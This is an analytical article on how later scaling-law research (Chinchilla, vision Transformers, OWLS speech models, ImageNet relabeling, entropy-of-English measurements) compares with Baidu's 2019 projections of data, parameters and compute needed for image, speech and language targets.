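- **Training curves.** They trained networks of 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each. For every amount of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss.
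- **Fixed budgets.** They set nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained networks of many sizes on each. The loss was lowest at a medium size, because a small network lacks capacity and a large one sees too little text.
- **Formula fit.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs.

All three methods gave nearly equal growth in parameters and tokens, which researchers call compute-optimal scaling. The table shows how much the network grows under each result when the data grows tenfold.

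| Estimate | Parameters grow as compute to the power | Tokens grow as compute to the power | Network growth for 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, two-layer LSTM | – | – | 5× |
| Hoffmann, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10× |
| Hoffmann, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9× |
| Hoffmann, formula fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 7× |
| Hoffmann, fixed budgets, computer code only | 0.53 | 0.47 | 13× |
| Kaplan | 0.73 | 0.27 | 500× |

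The Baidu exponent of 0.69 isn't strictly comparable with the others because Hestness and colleagues looked for the network with the lowest error on a given amount of data, regardless of the compute needed to train it. Kaplan and Hoffmann assumed plentiful text and looked for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every network and measured losses partway through. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than in a shorter run with its own schedule. This made short runs look less effective than they were. The Kaplan experiments also relied heavily on small networks, many with under 100 million parameters.

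DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its existing model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The team compared the two on 19 subsets of a large text benchmark, and Chinchilla had a lower loss on all of them. On general web text its loss was 3.5% lower, close to the 2.8% that the fitted formula gives. A better optimiser accounts for some of the gain.

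### Language: the effect of a floor

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted adds up three terms:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 nats per token should correspond to the entropy of the text. The other terms are the loss added by limited network size and limited training data. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the sum of these two terms is proportional to compute to the power −0.154. Halving the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69 therefore takes about 90 times the compute.

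This is far smaller than Kaplan's factor of a million, but the two formulas describe different quantities, and Hoffmann's predicts a higher absolute loss. The next table gives each formula's predicted loss, in nats per token, for an optimal run.

| Training compute | Kaplan | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.05 | 1.74 |

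The groups used different text collections and tokenizers, so the near-agreement at 10²² FLOP is partly luck. The projections diverge after that because Hoffmann's formula has a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Reducing the loss from 2.10 to 1.80 takes about 22 times the compute under Kaplan's formula and about 5,000 times under Hoffmann's.

### The word model again

Baidu's word model needed 77 billion words, or about 110 billion tokens at the ratio of words to tokens in Kaplan's dataset. Hoffmann's training-curve method gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the network would have 5.4 billion parameters instead of 23.8 billion. Training it would take about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the 3 × 10²² FLOP implied by Baidu's published running time.

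However, if the network grows in proportion to the data, 100 times the words requires 100 times the parameters and 10,000 times the compute, compared with 2,300 times in the Baidu projection. Total compute is still lower because the starting network is much smaller. For Baidu's original 768 million words, the rule gives about 54 million parameters, while Hestness and colleagues started with about a billion.

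The smaller network takes less compute to train but is less accurate on the same text. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 2.14 nats per token for the 23.8-billion-parameter network and 2.22 for the 5.4-billion-parameter one. A developer who can't get more text, the situation the Baidu experiments modelled, should choose a larger network than the compute-optimal one.

The loss floor matters much more than the size of the network. The word model had to reduce its loss from 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word. The table shows the growth recalculated with Hoffmann's exponents and several possible floors.

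| Floor (nats per word) | Data | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10× | 7× | 70× |
| 2.0 | 42× | 22× | 930× |
| 2.3 | 580× | 190× | 110,000× |
| 2.4 | 7,400× | 1,500× | 11 million× |

Shannon's lower limit for the entropy of English is about 2.3 nats per word, and Hoffmann's fitted constant is about 2.4. Both are rough guides to the Baidu dataset, but the target is so close to any plausible minimum loss that changing the assumed minimum by a tenth of a nat changes the projected compute a hundredfold. Baidu's multiplier of 2,300 corresponds to a minimum a little above 2.0.

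### Corrections to the compute-optimal rule

The floor is uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues inferred it from runs whose losses were still well above it. Their formula fit also disagrees with their other two methods at large scale. For a 67-billion-parameter network, the recommended training set is 1.5 trillion tokens under the training-curve method and 4.1 trillion under the formula fit. At 10 trillion parameters, it is 216 trillion tokens under the training-curve method and 1,400 trillion under the formula fit.

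*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) addressed this problem by partly reconstructing DeepMind's data and refitting the formula. The new fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods. The paper also found DeepMind's published confidence intervals implausibly narrow for a few hundred runs. In the formula fit, the interval for the parameter growth exponent was 0.454 to 0.455.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined another weakness, an ambiguity in how DeepMind counted its models' parameters. It concluded that the main results, including the nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters, hold even if those counts contain sizeable errors.

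Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best network size doesn't follow a perfectly straight line on log-log axes. Lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest runs have different slopes, and the bend suggests that very large compute budgets call for even smaller networks than the rule recommends. Zhao concludes more generally that a scaling law is a local empirical model, since the slope can differ between ranges.

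Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run its model billions of times may prefer a smaller network trained on far more text, because each use costs less. It would use more training compute than projected to reach the same loss.

### Images: a curve that bends at both ends

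For images, the main change was from ResNets to vision Transformers, which cut a picture into small patches and process them as tokens. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google trained a large family of them on web images for *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2022), then measured their error on ImageNet. Over about two orders of magnitude of compute, the best results followed a power law. At both ends the curve flattened, so the group fitted a formula with two extra constants:

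error = a · (C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error floor. The constant d matters only at very low compute, where the error levels off near that of random guessing.

The bend at low compute and the omission of an error floor both make a straight line through all the points too shallow. Near the floor, though, the line underestimates the compute needed, and Baidu's image target of 5% top-1 error is low enough for this to matter. If 2 points of error were irreducible and the Baidu exponents applied to the rest, going from 19.4% to 5% would take about 8,000 times the compute instead of 1,000. With a floor of 3%, it would take about 45,000 times. Refitting the curve with a floor would make it steeper and lower these figures somewhat. A floor of 5% or more would make the target impossible to reach.

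The change in training data also affects the projection. Baidu calculated that 103 million images like those in ImageNet would be needed, but the Google networks first learned from billions of web images and then adapted to ImageNet, so the shortage of labeled ImageNet images no longer limited them.

In *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023), Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues extended the compute-optimal approach from a vision Transformer's size to its shape, fitting separate scaling laws for its width, its depth and the size of its feed-forward layers. Their 400-million-parameter network was more accurate on ImageNet than one more than twice as large trained with about the same compute. A projection that assumes one fixed shape therefore overstates the number of parameters a classifier needs.

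### One design on several kinds of data

Comparing vision Transformers with ResNets mixes the effects of the data and the model design. Henighan and colleagues avoided that problem by training nearly the same Transformer on images, video and text. Their networks generated images instead of classifying them, and they measured cross-entropy.

For images, the reducible loss scaled as the number of parameters raised to a power between about −0.13 and −0.24, depending on the resolution and how the images were encoded. The power was about −0.24 for video and −0.07 for text. Halving the reducible loss would take between 18 and 200 times as many parameters for images, and about 20,000 times as many for text.

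The domains are in the same order as in the Baidu experiments, which is further evidence that the order comes from the data and not from the network design. The size of the gap is less certain, because Henighan and colleagues subtracted a loss floor only for images and video.

They also found that the best network size grew as compute to the power of roughly 0.7 for every kind of data, close to Kaplan's figure for text. Hoffmann and colleagues later revised Kaplan's figure to about 0.5 and expected a similar trade-off between parameters and data outside language, so the image and video figures may need the same revision.

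### Speech: predicting sound

The first scaling laws for Transformers on speech covered how well networks predicted sound, not how accurately they transcribed it. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands without transcripts. From a recording, the networks predicted the next ten short slices of sound, and the loss measured how far the prediction was from the real sound.

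Their formula includes both limits and a floor:

loss = [L∞^(1/α) + (N₀/N)^(α_N/α) + (D₀/D)^(α_D/α)]^α

N is the number of parameters, D the hours of audio and L∞ the floor of 0.316. N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. Because α is only 0.0136, the largest of the three terms almost entirely determines the result, so the network stops improving once it reaches the highest limit.

The exponents were very small, −0.0195 for data and −0.0160 for parameters, so lowering the loss by 5% would take 14 times the audio if data is the limit, or 25 times the parameters if model size is. But the loss had little room to fall. With 180 hours of audio, the formula gives a loss of 0.335, only 6% above the floor, and the data term reaches the floor at about 3,800 hours.

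Droppo and Elibol found a much steeper slope, −0.197 for Transformers, when they subtracted the loss floor and plotted the remaining loss against compute. At that slope, halving the remaining loss takes about 34 times the compute. The fitted floor, 0.306, was the same for Transformers and LSTMs, which they took as a sign that it depends on the data and not on the network. They had not yet tested whether a lower loss leads to better transcripts, so their results can't be used to estimate the compute needed to reach a given word error rate.

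### Speech: error rates at large scale

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, measured transcription errors directly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA trained 13 Transformers of 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on 11,000 to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. They fitted a pure power law, with no floor, to the word error rate:

WER = β · x^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the compute. Within one language, the formula's R² (the share of variation in the error rate that it explains) was about 0.95 for parameters and about 0.82 for compute.

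The table shows how far that formula can be extended, using the published word error rates (WER) of three network sizes and the exponents calculated between them.

| Language | 0.25 billion parameters | 1 billion | 18 billion | Exponent up to 1 billion | Exponent from 1 to 18 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.8% | 9.7% | 7.7% | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Spanish | 27.5% | 11.1% | 9.0% | −0.65 | −0.07 |
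| Italian | 37.9% | 13.9% | 9.8% | −0.72 | −0.12 |
| Dutch | 47.7% | 25.8% | 17.3% | −0.44 | −0.14 |

The curve flattens sharply after a billion parameters. A single straight line through all seven English sizes has a slope of about −0.16, so halving the error would take a network about 90 times larger. At the slope of the larger networks, it would take one about 6,000 times larger. Tests on six other English collections show the same flattening. Average WER fell from 12.1% to 6.3% between 0.25 and 9 billion parameters, but the relative drop between 2 and 9 billion was only 11%.

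Some of this flattening may come from the training procedure. Chen and colleagues used identical settings for every network, because they valued a controlled comparison more than the best possible result. Networks of all seven sizes trained on the same 180,000 hours. The largest networks might have done better with their own settings or with more data.

### More of the same recordings

The amount of training data in a language predicted its error rate much less well, with an R² of about 0.5. The R² compares different languages, so it doesn't measure how much more data would help any one of them. Spelling explains part of the scatter. The billion-parameter network had an 11.1% WER in Spanish after 2,000 hours of training data and 17.5% in French after 2,500, because Spanish spelling follows pronunciation much more closely.

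To measure the effect of the amount of data, the team trained a billion-parameter network on 11,000 to 180,000 hours of speech from the same mixture of sources. Accuracy soon levelled off in many languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, which gained little between 22,000 and 180,000 hours. It fell in some languages, probably because a similar language interfered, as Chinese did with Cantonese.

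The team then added 180,000 hours of recordings from YouTube. Korean, Polish and Dutch improved substantially even though the network was no larger, so its capacity wasn't what had held it back. The new recordings multiplied the Korean training data by 12, so quantity may explain that gain. They increased the Dutch data by only 70%, yet helped more than the earlier eightfold increase in similar recordings.

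This weakens Baidu's projection for speech, which called for 33 times the data. Its learning curve was based on random slices of one collection, so it can't show what happens when a collection runs out of variety. Collecting 33 times more of the same recordings might help much less than the curve suggests, and collecting more varied speech might help more.

Doubling the training data from 180,000 to 360,000 hours also did little for the largest network, which has 18 billion parameters. Its error on standard Mandarin and English tests stayed the same, and its character error rate fell from 7.5% to 7.2% in Japanese and from 15.2% to 15.0% in Korean.

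### Speech recognisers built on language models

Many newer recognisers connect a speech encoder, which turns sound into numerical features, to a large language model that writes the transcript. Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, compared ways of training one at Tencent, using an existing encoder and a language model of 7 billion parameters. For the best method they fitted this formula to the character error rate on two Mandarin tests:

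CER (%) = 28.24 · C^(−0.18)

C is the compute in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. At this slope, halving the error takes about 47 times the compute, close to the 39 times implied by Baidu's exponents for speech.

The formula is based on four runs, which used 2,000 to 10,000 hours of audio, and compute only doubled between the smallest and the largest. Much of that compute was also the same in every run, because each used an encoder already adjusted on all 10,000 hours. That adjustment took about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 38% to 75% of each run's total. The table compares each method's error with the amount of data rather than compute.

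| Parts of the recogniser adjusted | CER, 2,000 hours | CER, 10,000 hours | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between encoder and language model | 20.9% | 17.8% | −0.10 |
| Link, then language model | 13.9% | 11.3% | −0.13 |
| Link, then language model, then everything together | 15.8% | 10.4% | −0.26 |
| Encoder first, then link, then language model | 9.3% | 8.2% | −0.08 |

Going from 8.2% to Baidu's 4% target would take 55 times the compute by the published formula, but about 11,000 times the audio by the last row's exponent. Both figures extrapolate far beyond a very short fitted line, and neither is a usable projection. The method with the steepest slope is not the most accurate at any size tested. It improves fastest because it does badly with little data.

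The compute figures leave out the original training of the encoder and the language model, which can greatly reduce the need for transcribed speech. In *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) at Amazon studied networks that re-rank a recogniser's candidate transcripts. The error these networks could remove was proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.0146, so adding data reduced it very little. Pre-training on ordinary text cut the transcribed speech the smallest network needed for the same result by a factor of about 30. Ten times the parameters was worth about 5.3 times the data for pre-trained networks, but size made no difference without pre-training.

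Choosing between similar transcripts is partly a language problem, which may explain the flat curve. The *OWLS* experiments with Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin, where many written forms can share one sound, support this explanation. The small networks recognised sounds nearly as well as the large ones, but the large ones were much better at choosing the right characters. As recognisers improve, more of their remaining errors may be errors in choosing between written forms, and the speech curve would then come to resemble the language curve.

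### Does the old ranking survive?

The table shows what each formula implies for halving the error or loss. The floor column shows whether the researchers first subtracted the irreducible part.

| Domain | Formula | Floor subtracted | Compute to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Baidu, words | No | 46 million× |
| Language | Kaplan | No | 1 million× |
| Language | Hoffmann | Yes | 90× |
| Images | Baidu, top-1 error | No | 34× |
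| Speech | Baidu, character errors | No | 39× |
| Speech | Droppo and Elibol, sound prediction | Yes | 34× |
| Speech | *OWLS*, English, above 1 billion parameters | No | 6,000× |

Even with newer networks and better training, language models still need by far the most compute for the same proportional cut in their usual measure. But once researchers subtract the fitted floor, below which the measure can't fall, language looks only about three times as demanding as speech, and the uncertainty in the fitted floors is larger than that difference.

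The ranking of images and speech is much less certain. Baidu's exponents for the two were nearly equal. Large speech networks have since shown a much flatter curve, and the image curve has also bent. Nobody has measured both with the same design, the same kind of target and equally varied data.

The ranking by total compute also depends on how many epochs developers train for. With a compute-optimal network, Baidu's word model needs roughly 40 times as much compute as one epoch of its image or speech model, so an image classifier that trains for 100 epochs uses more compute in total than the word model.

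## Were the targets reached, and what did it take?

By late 2026, results were almost the reverse of the 2019 projection. Language models had the most distant targets and have probably reached them, with far less compute than Baidu's character-model projection implied. Image classifiers remain near 9% top-1 error, short of the 5% target, although developers have trained them on many more images than projected. Speech recognisers are close to their target if a rough conversion between error measures holds.

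### Projected and actual requirements

No later system was run on Baidu's tests under Baidu's conditions, so each comparison needs a substitute. I use Google's CoCa network (*CoCa*, 2022) for images, the 18-billion-parameter network from the OWLS experiments for speech, and OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports how well OLMo 2 1B and three other models predict English.

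| Domain and 2019 target | Later system and result | Data (projected / actual) | Parameters (projected / actual) | FLOP (projected / actual) | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 5% top-1 error | CoCa, 9.0% | 103 million images / about 5 billion | 732 million / 2.1 billion | 9 × 10¹⁹ / at least 5 × 10²² | Same test images, but CoCa learned mostly from web images and made several passes through them |
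| Speech, 4% character error rate | OWLS, 7.7% word error rate in English | 394,000 hours / 180,000 to 360,000 hours | 727 million / 18 billion | 10²⁰ / no comparable figure | Different recordings, word errors instead of character errors, 150 languages |
| Characters, 0.70 bits per character | OLMo 2 1B, probably below 0.70 at long contexts | 3.4 trillion characters / about 19 trillion | 146 billion / 1 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ / 2 × 10²² | Web text instead of the Billion Word set, and far more context |
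| Words, 2.48 nats per word (about 0.65 bits per character) | OLMo 2 1B, as above | 77 billion words / about 3 trillion | 23.8 billion / 1 billion | 3 × 10²² / 2 × 10²² | As above, and a much larger vocabulary |

The projected FLOP are for one epoch. The actual FLOP are estimates based on the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Translation has no row because its target was the percentage of word pieces predicted wrongly, but translation researchers usually score whole sentences, for example with BLEU.

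### Images: what it took to reach 9%

CoCa learned from pairs of images and text, half from a Google collection of about 3 billion labeled images and half from web images with noisy captions. The main run had 500,000 steps of 65,536 pairs, or about 33 billion pairs in total. It made 5 passes through the first collection and 10 through the second, so the network saw roughly 5 billion different images. The developers then trained it for another epoch on larger versions of the images and fine-tuned its image encoder to predict ImageNet's labels.

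The image half has 1 billion parameters and processes each image as 256 patches. At 6 FLOP per parameter per patch, it needs about 1.5 trillion FLOP per image, or 5 × 10²² for the main run. The text half and the extra epoch add to this. The main run took about five days on 2,048 of Google's TPUv4 chips, so each chip would have averaged at least 57 trillion FLOP per second. This is four to five times the usable speed that Hestness and colleagues assumed for an accelerator in 2019, which is plausible for a later chip.

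Under Baidu's exponents, cutting the error from 19.4% to the 9% that CoCa reached would take 12 times the data (about 15 million images), 250 million parameters and 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per epoch. Even with 100 epochs, the total is 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and CoCa used more than 100 times that. This comparison somewhat overstates how far off the projection was, because CoCa was also trained to write captions and match pictures with text. Still, CoCa was trained on almost 50 times as many different images as the projection required for 5% error, and its error was 4 points higher than that.

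The record has hardly moved since. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) lowered an existing network's error from 9.1% to 8.9% by training it with a new optimiser called Lion. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claimed a record error of 10.7% for networks whose parameters stay frozen while only a simple final layer learns the ImageNet classes. This test is harder than adjusting the whole network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

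Network size also predicts error poorly in this range. OpenCodePapers, a website that collects published results, lists a network with 362 million parameters at 9.8% error and one with 6.5 billion at 9.9%. This suggests that something other than size limits the score, though it doesn't show that size is useless, because the two networks also differ in design and training data.

### Images: mistakes in the labels

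The labels are a large part of the problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the set researchers use to report error. Seven trained annotators at the Czech Technical University marked every object that a person would notice immediately and that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They could consult suggestions from image-recognition models and revise class definitions that didn't match the pictures.

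One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labeled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, a very similar snake. The annotators confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

The table groups the images by what the annotators found. The last column gives the share that EVA-02, the strongest of the ten models tested, classified correctly under the new labels. Any valid label counts as correct.

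| Validation images | Number | Share of the set | EVA-02 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label correct, one valid label | 28,685 | 57.4% | 96.9% |
| Original label correct, several valid labels | 15,279 | 30.6% | 96.7% |
| Original label wrong | 4,150 | 8.3% | 34% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% | Not scored |

The original label is therefore wrong or meaningless for about 12% of the images. A classifier that always gave a correct answer would have an error of at least 12% on the original labels, which is higher than the error of the best networks now. Its error would be even higher than 12% because, on images with several valid labels, it would have to guess which one the original annotators chose.

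Real networks score higher than this "perfect" classifier by reproducing labeling mistakes. EVA-02 matched the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114 images that have a valid class, or about 43,940 images. At most about 42,570 of those matches can be on correctly labeled images, so EVA-02 must have given the wrong original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabeled images, about a third. Networks can learn such mistakes because they are often systematic. Volkov and colleagues point out that the search query used to find an image typically determined its label, and the training images came from similar searches.

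A top-1 error of 5% on the original labels would mean matching 47,500 of the 50,000. Only 43,964 are correct, so a classifier would also have to match at least 3,536 of the 6,036 faulty ones, or 59%. This may be possible, but it would measure how well a network has learned the habits of the people who built the dataset, so the 5% target is no longer a useful goal for image recognition.

On the corrected labels, EVA-02's error is 8.6%, which also misses the 5% target. About two-thirds of those errors are on images whose original label was wrong, where a network trained on similar labels is at a disadvantage. On images whose original label was correct, its error is only 3.2%. That is below 5%, but it understates the network's error because excluding the mislabeled images also excludes many difficult ones.

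The 12% is uncertain because the annotators were not experts in fine distinctions between species, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checking was still under way. In an earlier test on difficult images, they accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases where it disagreed with them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a lower figure from ReaL, an older relabeling project whose raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the validation images. However, ReaL can miss errors that no model proposed. Both figures are far above the 0.3% that the 2014 annotators reported, partly because the later teams reconsidered what the classes mean.

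Even at 6%, label faults would account for much of the remaining error, and they are concentrated in the images that networks get wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of difficult images, about half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* matched ImageNet images in this set to their originals, and for 39% of the matched images the ReaL raters had accepted none of the proposed classes.

Switching to a newer test set doesn't avoid label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2, which was collected in much the same way as ImageNet, have wrong labels.

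General-purpose models show how much the score depends on learning the original labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 72.5% of them, far fewer than EVA-02. On the corrected labels, its accuracy rose by 5.1 points to 77.6%, while EVA-02's rose by 0.05 points. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models relying less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality.

Top-5 error, the measure used for the 5% human figure, has continued to fall. OpenCodePapers lists a 2021 network at about 1%, which is still more than twice the 0.4% that Baidu's top-5 exponent gives for 81 times the data.

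### Speech: a target without a public test

Hestness and colleagues started from Baidu's own recordings, which are not a public benchmark, so nobody outside the company can check the 4% target directly. Public speech collections vary widely in difficulty. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, describes three of them:

- **LibriSpeech** has 960 hours of audiobooks read aloud by 2,484 speakers.
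- **Switchboard** has about 300 hours of telephone calls between 543 speakers, with hesitations and interruptions.
- **CHiME-6** has 50 hours of noisy speech from 20 speakers, recorded with distant microphones.

A recogniser can do well on the audiobooks and badly on the noisy recordings, so reaching 4% on one set doesn't mean reaching it on the others.

Speech recognisers may have passed the Switchboard target before the projection appeared. Microsoft's 2017 system had a word error rate of 5.1%, which is a character error rate of about 2.5% by the rough conversion used earlier, though it used several language models.

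The OWLS experiments provide a better test of the projected scale. Baidu projected 33 times 11,940 hours, or about 394,000 hours, and the largest OWLS dataset had 360,000. The networks closest in size to the projected 727 million parameters had 1 billion. The 1-billion-parameter network trained on 180,000 hours had an English word error rate of 9.7%, or a character error rate of about 5% by the same rough conversion. The 18-billion-parameter network had a word error rate of 7.7%, or a character error rate of just under 4%.

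The speech projection therefore came closest to what happened. A network slightly larger than projected, trained on less than half the projected audio, came within about a point of the target. But only some of the OWLS recordings, which covered 150 languages, were in English, and the test recordings were different. The OWLS curve also flattened above 1 billion parameters, which suggests that the last point was much harder to gain than the projection implied.

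The character error rates given earlier for Japanese, Korean and Mandarin are all above 4%. However, a Japanese or Chinese character usually stands for more than one English letter, so getting one wrong is a larger mistake, and these rates are weak evidence about whether English recognisers have reached 4%.

### Text: the entropy of English, measured again

The target of 0.70 bits per character for character models looked unreachable if Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character was right. Researchers can use language models to repeat his guessing game at a much larger scale. A model's average surprise per token, divided by the average number of characters per token, is an upper limit on the text's entropy per character.

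Scheibner and colleagues did this for nine collections of English text, including web pages, Wikipedia, news, stories and poetry. They kept only passages written entirely with 93 common characters, close to the 98 symbols in Baidu's character models. For web pages, they averaged over 30,000 passages and recorded how the surprise depended on the amount of preceding text.

With 100 characters of context, the results for web text lay within Shannon's limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The models kept improving out to about 10,000 characters, although Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at about 100. Some of the gain came from tokens that became almost perfectly predictable as the text went on. Web text showed no sign of a plateau, but poetry, which was harder to predict, seemed to approach one.

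The absence of a plateau allows a rough estimate of how low the entropy goes. In one simple kind of model, the words of a text depend only on a hidden variable, such as its subject, that the reader gradually works out. Scheibner and colleagues infer that such a model fits only if the entropy left once the reader knows that variable is less than half a bit per character. This suggests that the measured surprise at the longest contexts had already fallen to around half a bit, below the 0.70-bit target.

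Other recent estimates are higher:

| Estimate | Method | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's limits, 1951 | People guessing letters | A biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| 2.56 nats per token, 2026 | Language model | English text | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Pattern counts, 2026 | No language model | Project Gutenberg prose | 0.77 |

The second row comes from *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), which describes its result as consistent with Shannon's 1 bit per character. At 3 to 4 characters per token, the ratio that paper uses, 2.56 nats per token is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. At the 4.79 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues measured for web text with OLMo 2 1B, it is 0.77 bits. Without a character count that matches the token count, the same model can therefore fall on either side of a target.

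The third row comes from *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which counts how often each character follows a given sequence of earlier characters and groups sequences with similar continuations. The text contained only lowercase letters and spaces, as in Shannon's experiment. The figure is a rough estimate for English because the paper used it only to compare human prose with text by GPT-5, which came out at 0.74.

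The entropy of English depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the reader has already seen. Baidu's 0.70-bit target is probably above the entropy of long web pages but could be below that of short passages or poetry.

### Text: what the models used

The next table compares Baidu's projected character model with the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested. The character and FLOP counts are estimates based on the measured characters per token for web text and 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

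| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training characters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's projected character model | 146 billion | – | 3.4 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| DCLM 1.7B, trained by the Princeton team | 1.7 billion | 28 billion | 0.13 trillion | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 19 trillion | 2 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 43 trillion | 7 × 10²² |
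| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 170 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ |

OLMo 2 1B used more than five times as much text as Baidu projected, but its network was about 150 times smaller and its training took about 160 times less compute. If its surprise on long web pages is below 0.70 bits per character, as the half-bit inference suggests, the projection greatly overestimated the compute needed. DeepMind's fitted formula supports this, giving a loss of about 2.17 nats per token for a network of this size trained on 4 trillion tokens. That is 0.65 bits per character at 4.79 characters per token, though DeepMind used different text and a different tokenizer.

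The word-model projection comes much closer on compute, at 3 × 10²² FLOP compared with about 2 × 10²² for OLMo 2 1B. But OLMo 2 1B has 24 times fewer parameters than projected and trained on almost 40 times as many words, so two large errors roughly cancel out.

The three models from large laboratories performed almost identically on web text beyond 1,000 characters of context, although Qwen3 8B used about 70 times as much training compute as OLMo 2 1B. This could mean that more compute now improves prediction very little, but there are other explanations. Qwen3 and Llama were trained on many languages, and both learned partly from the outputs of larger models, whose compute the table leaves out. Qwen3 was also trained further after it had learned to predict text, which can make a model worse at prediction.

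The Princeton team's own model trained for about 30 hours on eight GPUs. It predicted less well than the others but showed the same slow improvement with longer context. When the team tested it at intervals during training, its predictions at short contexts were soon almost as good as they would get, while those at long contexts improved much more slowly.

Much of the difference from Baidu's projection comes from context. Baidu's character models processed sequences of 150 characters, while the modern models reach their lowest surprise only after thousands. It is unclear whether any of the modern models would reach 0.70 bits with only 150 characters of context, since the results at 100 characters lie somewhere between 0.6 and 1.3. The modern models have therefore probably reached Baidu's target number, but on an easier version of the task.

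Surprise can also be low because a model partly memorized the passage during training. Its surprise then falls below the entropy the passage would have for a new reader. The risk is high for web text, Wikipedia and old books, which are standard training material. The Princeton team trained its own model on a filtered subset of the same web collection that provided the test passages.

The best protection against memorization is to test models on text written after their training data ends. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles for this reason, since each article is dated. They found the slow improvement with context across the collections they studied, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of it. But they couldn't tell whether the differences between genres come from the texts themselves or from how much of each genre the models had seen. An estimate of half a bit per character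 for web pages could therefore be too low for new text.

### "Decades to centuries"

In 2019, Hestness and colleagues wrote that, by simple estimates, reaching their targets would take "decades to centuries on current systems." Those estimates assume a single accelerator, so they measure the computation required and don't predict when the targets would be reached.

Developers had already trained Go-playing models on the scale of the word and translation projections. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, lists DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, as the first models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP. Each used at least three times the compute projected for one epoch of the word model and five times that for one epoch of the translation model. Language models reached the same scale in 2020 with Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3.

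The 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP projected for the character model took a little longer to reach. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over twice the projected amount. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, four years after Hestness and colleagues presented their projection. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers announced about two per month during 2024. Training a model at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars.

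These counts are estimates. To find the models, Epoch AI searched recent releases, the top of benchmark rankings and the most downloaded open models, concentrating on companies known to have enough hardware. It may have missed models that their developers never announced.

The Princeton run used eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and implies an average of about 330 trillion FLOP per second on each, roughly 26 times the usable speed that Baidu assumed for one accelerator. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform the character model's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. Baidu's estimate was 9,600 years on a single accelerator. A real run would take longer than two weeks, because a recurrent network with 146 billion parameters would have to be split over many chips and would use them less efficiently than a Transformer does.

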